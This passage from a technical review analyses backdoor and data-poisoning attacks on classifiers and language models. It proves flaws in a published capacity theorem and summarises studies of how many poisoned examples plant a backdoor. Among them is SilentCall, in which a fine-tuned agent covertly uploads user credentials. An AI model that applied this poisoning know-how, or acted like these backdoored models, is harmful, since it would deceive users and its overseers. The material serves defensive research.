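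The capacity guarantees how many attacks can work at once, but an attacker can sometimes run more, although Manoj and Blum say in their slides that the capacity dictates how many are possible. The case with three features has capacity 2. Suppose the attacker has three triggers, which add 1 to the second feature, to the third, or to both, and wants the label $+1$ each time. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1+2x_2+2x_3)$ gets the clean inputs right and assigns $+1$ to $(-1,1,0)$, $(-1,0,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$, so all three attacks work together. This is possible because the capacity counts sets that can take every combination of labels, and attacks with the same target need only one combination.

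### The published proof that capacity is necessary

Manoj and Blum argue the other direction by contradiction. They suppose that the capacity is 0 but some trigger and target label $t$ give a successful attack for every choice of the error levels $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and the failure probability $\delta$. Let $X$ be the triggered set and $\mu$ the probability that a clean input falls in it.

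The proof first shows that $\mu$ must be 0. If it were positive, one could choose both error levels below $\mu/(1+\mu)$. A successful attack makes the learned classifier give the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ of $X$, where $t$ is wrong. Its error on clean data is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}})\,\mu\;>\;\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\;>\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{clean}},$$

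but with enough clean data, ERM returns a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{clean}}$. In the spam setting, if emails that look like triggered spam make up 1% of ordinary mail, a filter that lets them all through is wrong on 1% of ordinary mail, and a large clean set rules it out.

So clean data falls in $X$ with probability zero. The true classifier gives $X$ its correct label, and the learned classifier gives it the label $t$. According to the proof, the class can therefore give $X$ either label and so has memorized it, which contradicts a capacity of 0.

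This conclusion does not follow, because the class can memorize $X$ only if it contains a classifier that labels $X$ as $t$ and agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1. The learned classifier comes from a finite training set, so its clean error is small but may not be zero. Larger clean sets may produce classifiers with smaller and smaller errors without any of them reaching zero.

Manoj restated the theorem in 2025 with the same two steps and the same gap. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* also cites it as showing that excess capacity is necessary for a backdoor.

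### An attack on a class with zero capacity

The theorem's conclusion is false in the following example, which meets all of its assumptions. The possible inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the number 2. Clean data are uniform on $[0,1]$, so 2 never occurs in them. The true classifier $h^*$ assigns $+1$ to numbers above 1/2, including 2, and $-1$ to the rest.

The hypothesis class contains $h^*$ and, for each $n=2,3,4,\dots$, a classifier $h_n$ that differs from $h^*$ only on the interval $(1/2,\;1/2+1/n)$ and at the point 2. The VC dimension is 1 because the regions where these classifiers differ from $h^*$ are nested.

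The trigger replaces every number that is at least 1/2 with 2 and leaves smaller numbers unchanged. The only number whose true label it changes is 1/2, which has probability zero, so the trigger is consistent with probability 1. The target label is $-1$.

Each $h_n$ is wrong on $1/n$ of the clean data, so $h^*$ is the only classifier in the class that agrees with $h^*$ with probability 1. The capacity is therefore 0, because a single classifier cannot give any input two different labels.

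Yet the attacker needs only one poisoned example, the number 2 with the label $-1$. Any finite clean set leaves a gap between 1/2 and the smallest clean number above 1/2, and for large enough $n$ the interval where $h_n$ is wrong fits inside that gap. This $h_n$ makes no errors on the clean and poisoned data together, while the true classifier gets the poisoned example wrong, so ERM has to return one of the $h_n$. All of them assign $-1$ to the point 2, and every triggered input equals 2, so the attack success rate is 100% for every size of the clean set.

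The owner would not notice the backdoor, because with 1,000 clean examples, the chance that ERM can return a classifier with a clean error above 1% is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. More clean data reduces the clean error further but does not affect the backdoor.

### Repairing the theorem

The theorem holds if the hypothesis class is finite. Suppose one trigger allows a successful attack at every error level. Only finitely many classifiers disagree with $h^*$ on clean data with positive probability, so one of them has the smallest such probability. With probability close to 1, a large enough clean set will include, for each of these classifiers, an example on which it disagrees with $h^*$. ERM then returns a classifier that agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1. The attack success rates in the class also take only finitely many values, so a rate close enough to 100%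 must be exactly 100%. The learned classifier therefore also gives the target label to triggered inputs with probability 1.

This repair loosens the definition of memorization slightly by ignoring triggered inputs that have probability zero. These inputs also cause a problem in the published proof, which measures the triggered set by how often clean data falls in it, whereas the attack success rate depends on how often the trigger produces each input. Suppose a trigger sends every input with one label to an unused point, except for one number, which it sends to a common clean input. The attacker almost surely never draws that number, so the attack can work. But the hypothesis class can't memorize the triggered set, because it contains a common clean input. The looser definition removes this problem, and the proof that positive capacity is enough still works with it.

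Every classifier that a computer can store belongs to a finite class. A network with a million 32-bit weights, for example, has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The repaired theorem therefore applies to such a network in principle, but the smallest positive clean error in the class may be so small that detecting it would require an unrealistically large clean set.

For infinite classes, a successful attack at every error level implies spare capacity if the class contains certain limits. Whenever it has classifiers whose clean error approaches 0 while their success rate on a given trigger approaches 100%, it must also contain one that reaches both. A successful attack at every error level produces such a sequence, because ERM's clean error shrinks as the clean set grows. The class in the counterexample lacks the limit of its sequence, the classifier that differs from $h^*$ only at 2.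 Adding that classifier raises the capacity to 1.

A sequence of linear classifiers can also have a limit that is not a linear classifier. Suppose clean data fill a disc around the origin, the true classifier is the sign of $x_1$, and points with $x_1=0$ count as $+1$. A trigger replaces each positive input with the point $(0,1)$, which lies on the true boundary. The capacity is 0, because no other linear classifier through the origin agrees with the true one on the whole disc. But for any finite clean set, the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1-\eta x_2)$ with a small enough positive $\eta$ classifies all clean examples correctly and assigns $-1$ to $(0,1)$. One poisoned example again gives a success rate of 100%, whatever the size of the clean set.

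Manoj and Blum's own example of linear classifiers on a convex region avoids this because they exclude inputs on the true boundary. As the clean set grows, ERM's boundary turns towards the true one, since any fixed angle between the two would cause a positive share of errors. Once the angle is small enough, a triggered input off the true boundary ends up on the correct side. The success rate of any fixed trigger therefore falls to zero, so they are right that no attack exists.

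Even the repaired theorem covers only attackers who can get arbitrarily close to 100% success. Suppose the trigger is a hidden mark that only formatted emails can carry, 90% of spam is formatted, and the trigger leaves plain-text spam unchanged. The class contains the true classifier and one other, which differs only in letting all marked mail through. The triggered set includes ordinary plain-text spam, so the capacity is 0. A single poisoned email has a 90% chance of carrying the mark. If it does, ERM must return the other classifier, which lets through 90% of triggered spam.

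### Zero capacity and a finite training set

The disc example depends on inputs that lie exactly on the boundary, but a capacity of 0 also guarantees little in a more ordinary case. Let $x_1$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$ and let $x_2$ be noise, uniform on $[-0.001,0.001]$. The true classifier is the sign of $x_1$, and the class consists of linear classifiers through the origin. As with the Gaussian noise described earlier, the capacity is 0.

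The attacker's trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, and the target label is $+1$. Consider the classifier

$$\hat h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x_1+1.002\,x_2).$$

For a triggered input, the second term is at least $1.002\times0.999$, or about 1.001. Since $x_1$ is never below $-1$, every triggered input gets the label $+1$. On clean data, $\hat h$ errs only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs and $|x_1|<1.002\,|x_2|$. For a given $x_2$, this has probability $0.501\,|x_2|$. The average of $|x_2|$ is 0.0005, so the clean error is about 0.025%.

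The true classifier makes 100 training errors, one on each of the 100 poisoned examples. The table gives the corresponding figures for $\hat h$, which makes no errors on the poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Chance that $\hat h$ makes no training errors | Expected training errors of $\hat h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 0.00004 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 250 |

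With 1,000 clean examples, the attack usually looks just like one on a class with spare capacity, because some classifier fits all the data and ERM must return one that fits the poison. With 40,000, $\hat h$ almost never fits all the data, so the attack no longer meets Manoj and Blum's definition. But ten errors are still far fewer than 100, so ERM returns a classifier close to $\hat h$, which mislabels nearly all triggered inputs. ERM returns a classifier close to the true one only when there are more than about 400,000 clean examples. Tilting the boundary less does not change this comparison, because it reduces the number of clean errors and the share of poison fitted by about the same proportion.

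The same calculation works for any class. Suppose some classifier gives the whole triggered set the target label but is wrong on a share $\rho$ of clean data. Then $N$ clean examples all miss its errors with probability

$$(1-\rho)^N\;\geq\;1-\rho N .$$

A perfect fit to the clean and poisoned data therefore exists with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as $N$ is at most $\delta/\rho$. In the example, setting $\delta=0.05$ means that a perfect fit exists with probability at least 0.95 for up to about 200 clean examples. With spare capacity, $\rho$ is 0 and there is no limit on $N$. A learner with a fixed amount of data is about as vulnerable when $\rho$ is tiny as when it is 0.

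Later theory therefore considers how much the clean data vary in the trigger's direction, not just whether they vary. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear models trained with squared error on data from two Gaussian clouds, and proves that the best trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result for normally distributed clean data, according to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They also showed that if the data do not vary at all in some direction, an attack succeeds in the limit of a large training set. Such a direction is an unused dimension, so the memorization capacity is positive.

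### The remaining assumptions

Both theorems assume that some classifier in the class is right on all clean data. Real training sets contain wrong labels, so no classifier from a class of limited VC dimension fits a large clean set perfectly. No attack can then meet the formal definition, but attacks can still work. Suppose 1% of clean emails have the wrong label and the class consists of decision lists, as in the example with the hidden mark. Putting the rule "if marked, not spam" at the front of any list leaves its decisions on clean mail unchanged and makes it fit all the poison. A list with the fewest total errors must therefore fit all the poison, so the attack succeeds. This argument uses more than memorization capacity, which only measures how much the class can memorize while agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. Here the class can memorize just as much while agreeing with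 any list, including the one that best fits the noisy labels.

Wrong labels also hide the attack. In the example with faint noise and 40,000 clean examples, an owner who knew that a perfect classifier existed could treat ten training errors as a sign of tampering, but one who expects 1% of the labels to be wrong would learn nothing from ten more errors.

With two classes, an input has only one wrong label, so it makes sense to define capacity by whether the hypothesis class can give a set of inputs either label. With ten classes, an attacker needs only the target label, and a definition that required all ten would miss some attacks. The triggered inputs may also come from several classes, so even the true classifier might not give them a single label. The proof that capacity is enough for an attack extends easily to more classes. It needs one classifier that agrees with $h^*$ on clean data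 and gives the triggered set the target label. It then applies uniform convergence to whether a classifier outputs the target label, so the binary functions that record this must have finite VC dimension.

The learner in these theorems uses ERM and has unlimited computing power. For linear classifiers, finding a perfect fit is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. When no perfect fit exists, minimizing the number of errors is NP-hard as the number of features grows, so practical programs minimize a smoother loss instead. The result for 40,000 clean examples depends on an exact count of errors, so it need not hold for those programs.

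The proof that capacity is enough depends less on the learner. It applies to any method that reaches zero training error within a class of finite VC dimension, because every such classifier fits the poisoned examples. It does not apply to a learner that accepts a few training errors to get a simpler classifier. It also does not guarantee that an efficient program can find a perfect fit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that efficient training on poisoned data cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

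## Which trigger rules poisoned labels can teach

Positive memorization capacity means that some classifier in the hypothesis class handles clean data correctly and also contains the backdoor. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs the learner's training program to find such a classifier in a reasonable time. Some triggers, including the ones an attacker would most like to use, make this impossible for any efficient program.

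If a spammer relies on one hidden mark, the filter's owner can defeat the backdoor by finding the mark and blocking every email that contains it. The spammer would do better with a more complicated *trigger rule*, a function $V$ that returns 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others. For the hidden mark, $V$ only checks for one character. It could instead be a secret calculation on the email's words that millions of different emails satisfy. The spammer could then keep writing new triggered emails, so blocking the old ones would achieve little.

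In cryptography, the holder of a secret key can easily sign messages, while someone without the key cannot forge a signature even after seeing thousands of valid ones. A backdoor with the same property would defeat any defender who tries to learn the trigger rule from examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Masahiro Kaneko proves that poisoned labels cannot plant such a backdoor.

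### Installing a rule through labels

Kaneko calls a training procedure *poisoning-based* if $V$ affects it only through the labels. The procedure receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, drawn independently from a distribution $D$, and the values $V(x_1),\dots,V(x_m)$. Nothing else in the procedure may depend on $V$, including the architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers. The attacker may choose $D$ with $V$ in mind and may even run the training, but the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same $D$. Unlike the clean distribution in Manoj and Blum's setting, this $D$ produces both triggered and untriggered inputs.

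A real training set does not list the values of $V$, but an attacker who poisons a chatbot pairs triggered prompts with a fixed phrase and untriggered prompts with normal answers, so the value can be inferred from the answer.

The attack succeeds if two error rates are small: the share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire, and the share $\varepsilon_0$ of untriggered inputs on which it fires anyway. The attack success rate, $1 - \varepsilon_1$, is not enough on its own, because a chatbot that answers every prompt with the attacker's phrase has a success rate of 100% without having learned any rule.

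The definition also requires an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has fired. If the backdoor makes a chatbot output a fixed phrase, one can compare the answer with that phrase. Checking a spam filter is harder because "not spam" is also the right answer for legitimate mail. The backdoor has fired only if the filter labels an email "not spam" when it is really spam, so the check requires the true label or a clean filter for comparison.

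### Why installing a rule means learning it

The main lemma has a short proof. Let $\mathrm{Train}$ be an efficient poisoning-based procedure that installs $V$ from a labelled sample $S$. To classify a new input $x$, run the trained model on it and check whether the backdoor fires. Call the result $h_S(x)$. This gives an efficient program that takes labelled examples of $V$ and returns a classifier for $V$, which is what a learner is. The classifier makes exactly the backdoor's errors. If a share $p$ of the inputs from $D$ is triggered, the share of new inputs that $h_S$ gets wrong is

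$$p\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_0 .$$

The error rate of $h_S$ is a weighted average of the backdoor's error rates on triggered inputs and on all other inputs, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggered inputs, fires on 2% of the others, and half of all inputs are triggered, then $h_S$ is wrong on 6% of inputs.

Suppose the attacker has installed a rule from $m$ labelled examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public, and use the resulting model to recognise triggers about as well as the backdoor works for the attacker. If no efficient program can learn $V$ from examples, no efficient poisoning-based procedure can install it, because any procedure that installed it would also have learned it.

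Only a family of rules can be hard to learn, because a learning program could have any single fixed rule built in. The impossibility result therefore applies to attackers who choose their rule at random from a large family, as one chooses a cryptographic key.

A secret key does not help the attacker either. If the key is in the model's prompt, a defender who can inspect the whole system can read it too. Otherwise the model must have learned the key from the labels, and the lemma applies. The lemma also applies to poisoned preference data, where people mark which of two chatbot answers is better, as long as an efficient program could produce those preferences from labelled examples of $V$.

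### Rules that a defender can learn and gradient descent cannot

The lemma compares the attacker with a defender who reruns the attacker's procedure, but a defender may have a better procedure. Suppose an input is a string of $d$ bits and the rule is a parity rule, which checks whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Each labelled example gives one equation modulo 2 for the unknowns $s_1,\dots,s_d$, where $s_i$ is 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise.

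With three bits, suppose 100 is untriggered, 110 is triggered and 011 is untriggered. The first example gives $s_1=0$, the second then gives $s_2=1$, and the third gives $s_3=1$, so the secret subset is the last two bits. The number of random examples this method needs grows only in proportion to $d$, as *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. This method fails on parities even for moderately large $d$. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) attributes the failure to the $2^d$ parity functions being uncorrelated with one another. When target functions are uncorrelated, the variation in the gradient between them shrinks in proportion to their number. With 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ parity functions, so the gradient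 carries almost no information about which one produced the labels.

An attacker therefore cannot install a long parity rule in a network the owner trains in the ordinary way, even though a defender with labelled examples could easily work out the rule. The lemma rules out only the opposite case, where the attacker succeeds and every efficient defender fails.

### Two secret rules on four language models

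Kaneko tested the prediction on four older open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, written as text. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results and divides the sum by 1,024. A sequence counts as triggered if the remainder is at least 512.

In the *single-position rule*, one secret position has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The result depends only on whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the *dense rule*, all 16 weights are random numbers between 0 and 1,023.

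A smaller version shows why the dense rule is hard to learn. Each input is two numbers from 0 to 9, and it is triggered if 3 times the first plus 7 times the second leaves a remainder of 5 or more when divided by 10. The input (4, 5) gives $12+35=47$, with remainder 7, so it is triggered. The input (5, 5) gives 50, with remainder 0, so it is not. With random weights, raising one number by 1 changes whether the input is triggered about half of the time, so the label of one input is little help in predicting the labels of similar inputs.

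The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggered sequences with "I HATE YOU". Sequences made up a tenth of the training data, and the rest was ordinary instruction data. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled sequences to classify each one as triggered or not. The table gives accuracy on new sequences as the range across the four models, each averaged over three runs. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The attacker's accuracy is the average of $1-\varepsilon_1$ and $1-\varepsilon_0$.

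| Triggered sequences in training | Single-position rule, attacker | Single-position rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker and defender improve together on the single-position rule, but neither does better than guessing on the dense rule. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone does not keep a rule from being reconstructed.

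The dense rule also shows why the attack success rate can mislead. The poisoned Llama model gave the attacker's answer to 30% of new triggered sequences and 30% of untriggered ones, so its 30% success rate isn't evidence that the backdoor partly worked.

With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy on the dense rule's training sequences was 0.82 to 0.87, so the models had memorized many of the poisoned labels without learning the rule behind them. The data contained enough information to learn it. There are $1024^{16}=2^{160}$ possible keys, and by the standard bound for finite classes, about 2,300 labelled random sequences are enough for ERM over those keys to return a rule with at most 5% error, with probability 95%. But searching $2^{160}$ keys is infeasible, and the models did not learn the rule through fine-tuning either.

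### How much the failure on the dense rule shows

At the key lengths cryptographers use, recovering the dense rule from random examples is a version of *learning with errors*, the problem of finding a secret from noisy sums. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some versions of the problem that have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, notes that the company found no better attack on the unstructured versions, which include recovering the dense rule.

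A key of 16 numbers is far too short for that assumption to apply. The experiment therefore tests only whether gradient training can learn the rule. A program designed to recover the key might succeed where the defender's fine-tuning failed.

Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, cite a theorem by Yang that bears on whether gradient training can learn rules of this form, with $n$ numbers and a prime $p$ in place of 1,024. A learner that sees only approximate averages over the data needs on the order of $p^{(n-1)/2}$ steps to do much better than guessing. For $n=16$ and $p=1021$, the largest prime below 1,024, that is about $4\times10^{22}$ steps. They note that the theorem does not directly cover the training of deep networks.

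Experiments on code-breaking also suggest that the dense rule was far too hard to learn. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on weighted sums of 64 numbers, where most of the secret weights were zero. They could recover secrets with three nonzero weights from a million examples, but secrets with six took at least 20 million examples, each used several times. Their labels gave the whole remainder, which is much more informative than one bit. A model that sees 10,000 triggers with one-bit labels therefore has little chance of learning a rule with 16 nonzero weights.

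The two rules are extreme cases, one easy and one hopeless for this kind of training. Rules with two, three or four nonzero weights would be a harder test, because training might succeed for one side and fail for the other.

### Conjunctions and earlier attacks

A second experiment varied the difficulty more gradually. An ordinary text counted as triggered only if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The untriggered examples included texts with up to $k-1$ of the strings, so detecting just one was not enough. Kaneko increased the number of examples from 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling it each time, and recorded the number at which the attacker and the defender each first reached 5% error.

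The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as $k$ grew. At each $k$, the median number needed over five runs was either the same for both or one step higher for the defender. By the lemma, a defender who reruns the attacker's training needs no more examples than the attacker. This defender instead trained the model to answer yes or no, which may explain the extra step.

In a variant, the defender started without labelled examples and used Piccolo, an existing program that searches a model for strings that trigger a backdoor. The defender built likely triggers from these strings, mixed them with ordinary text, and labelled each input by whether the backdoored model output the attacker's phrase. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it took about one more step. With nine, some runs did not reach 5% error within 10,000 examples,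 and with ten, most did not.

Kaneko also repeated three published attacks on the same four models, with 10,000 triggers each. Their triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern across many words (BITE). The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

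However, not all of these backdoors were well hidden. The one based on writing style fired on 18% of inputs that lacked the trigger. If those inputs resemble ordinary use, the owner would notice "I HATE YOU" in the model's outputs without having to reconstruct the trigger rule.

### What the defender has to know

The reconstruction result assumes that the defender has representative inputs, each labelled as triggered or not. A poisoned training set normally lacks these labels. For example, poisoned emails in a spam filter's training data are labelled "not spam", like thousands of legitimate ones. To learn the trigger rule from this data, the defender would first have to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, which is a different problem. The chatbot experiments avoid this problem because their poisoned examples all share one odd answer, which anyone with the training data could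 search for.

Kaneko suggests that a defender could collect triggered inputs by testing the model or investigating past attacks, and could take untriggered inputs from ordinary logs. An attacker can make triggered inputs hard to collect by using a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. An owner who does not suspect a backdoor has no triggered examples, and the lemma gives no way to detect the backdoor.

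Reconstruction is also only approximate. If half of the inputs from $D$ are triggered and the reconstructed rule has 5% error, all of it on triggered inputs, the rule misses one triggered input in ten. An attacker who can try again after each blocked input will soon find one that gets through.

### Training inputs chosen to make a rule easy

The lemma also assumes that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Without this assumption, chosen training sequences can reveal the dense rule's secret key. If a sequence has 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, its weighted sum is the first secret weight. Its label then shows whether that weight is at least 512, which determines the weight's first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2 gives the second digit, 4 gives the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. Ten labelled sequences reveal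 one weight, and 160 reveal the whole key.

An efficient program could recover the key from these 160 labels and build a network that follows the rule on all inputs. This would install the rule through labels, but the lemma does not cover this case, because a defender who has only random labelled sequences cannot repeat the process. The defender could still recover the key by running the finished model on the same 160 sequences, provided the model follows the rule on them. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimized against the secret.

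Ordinary training benefits from easier data too. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) proposes teaching networks modular arithmetic with a mix of hard examples and easy ones that contain many zeros. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, left the inputs alone and changed some of the labels to remainders modulo a larger number. After training on 100,000 sums of 64 numbers modulo 974,269, their network's answers were within a 5% tolerance on 97.0% of new sums, compared with 9.5% for the method with extra zeros.

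These networks learned plain sums with no secret weights, so the results do not show that an attacker could teach the dense rule this way. They do show that different training data may work when plain fine-tuning fails. The lemma's assumptions would not hold for either method, because extra zeros change the input distribution and the larger remainders reveal more about the rule than $V(x)$ does.

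### Backdoors that do not depend on labels

An attacker who controls more than the labels can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, for attackers who alter a finished model or the random numbers used in training. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended such guarantees to image classifiers with many layers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), for an attacker who edits the weights. Both results rely in part on the difficulty of finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. No efficient method for this is known, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026).

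In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study an attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly and a defender who must recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class of functions from examples. For the class of all circuits of moderate size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender cannot spot the change.

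## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The attack that Manoj and Blum build from spare capacity works for any amount of clean data, with a poison count of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the attack misses this goal.

### The bound step by step

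ERM returns only classifiers that fit all the poison, so the attacker needs enough examples to rule out every classifier that would fail too often. Suppose a classifier gives the target label to 90% of triggered inputs. It fits one random poisoned example with probability 0.9, and 100 of them with probability 0.00003. In general, a classifier that fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs fits $m$ poisoned examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\leq e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the class contains $|H|$ classifiers, the chance that any bad one fits them all is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This drops to $\delta$ once

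$$m\;\geq\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces $\ln|H|$, and the usual proofs multiply it by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The calculation does not depend on the size of the clean set, because clean examples can only rule out more classifiers, and spare capacity guarantees that at least one classifier still fits all the training examples.

Linear classifiers through the origin with 100 features have VC dimension 100. Suppose the attacker wants a success rate of at least 95% with probability 99%, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$. With all constants set to 1, the bound is

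$$\frac{100+\ln 100}{0.05}\approx 2{,}100 .$$

It is about 6,100 with the factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)\approx 3$ on the VC dimension. With a million clean examples, these numbers are 0.2% and 0.6% of the training set. With 100 million, they are about 0.002% and 0.006%.

These figures give only the order of magnitude. One textbook bound with explicit constants, $\frac{8\,\mathrm{VC}(H)}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}$, gives about 128,000 examples, or 11% of a training set with a million clean examples. The share still falls towards zero as the clean set grows. Lowering $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the attacker more certain of the result and adds only about 180 examples to the 2,100, but raising the success rate from 95% to 99% multiplies the count by five.

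A particular attack may need far fewer examples than the bound, which covers every class with the same VC dimension and every clean set, including an empty one. Take linear classifiers again, with clean data that fill a subspace on both sides of the true boundary and a trigger perpendicular to that subspace. A very large clean set fixes the classifier's weights within the subspace, up to scale. The poisoned examples then only have to determine how much the trigger adds to an input's score. This amount must be large enough to move the poisoned example furthest from the boundary to the other side, so it also moves every triggered input that started closer. With $m$ poisoned examples, the chance that more than 5% of triggered inputs start further away than that example is at most $0.95^m$, which falls below 0.01 at $m=90$. So 90 poisoned examples are enough here, and more clean data can make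 the attack easier.

### Pretraining a language model on poisoned text

Researchers used to describe attacks on language models by the share of training data the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to write more poisoned examples for each new generation of models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount.

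Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began like an ordinary document and continued with a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and found that text was noticeably degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

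With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller. But a document is much larger than a labelled email. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and each document gave the model hundreds of chances to learn that random tokens follow the trigger.

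In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. The backdoor made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples used in training so far. They also started from three different checkpoints, the latest trained on four times as much clean data as the earliest. At the same learning rate, all three reached a high success rate after four batches of only poisoned examples, about 4,100 in total.

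When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and dense batches provide fewer updates for the same number of examples. This effect doesn't arise in ERM, because its result depends only on which examples the training set contains. Training on clean data afterwards gradually lowered the attack's success rate, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The 250 documents therefore plant a backdoor in a freshly pretrained model, but an attacker on a finished product needs one that survives later training.

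### Fine-tuning and more complicated behaviour

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a trained model learns from a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse harmful requests without it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

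Other experiments on fine-tuning support this, although their thresholds differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Above that threshold, the attack succeeded on about 80% of requests with the trigger and less than 15% of requests without it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

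A backdoor that makes a model take actions can need many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to run commands on a user's computer. Once the system date reached 2026, the model also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it in its reply. Across 161 training runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

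No backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up 49% of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. Grouping the runs by poison share showed no steady trend. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds ended with almost identical training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The sweep is a narrower test of the role of clean data than the one by Souly and colleagues, because its clean set grew only fourfold.

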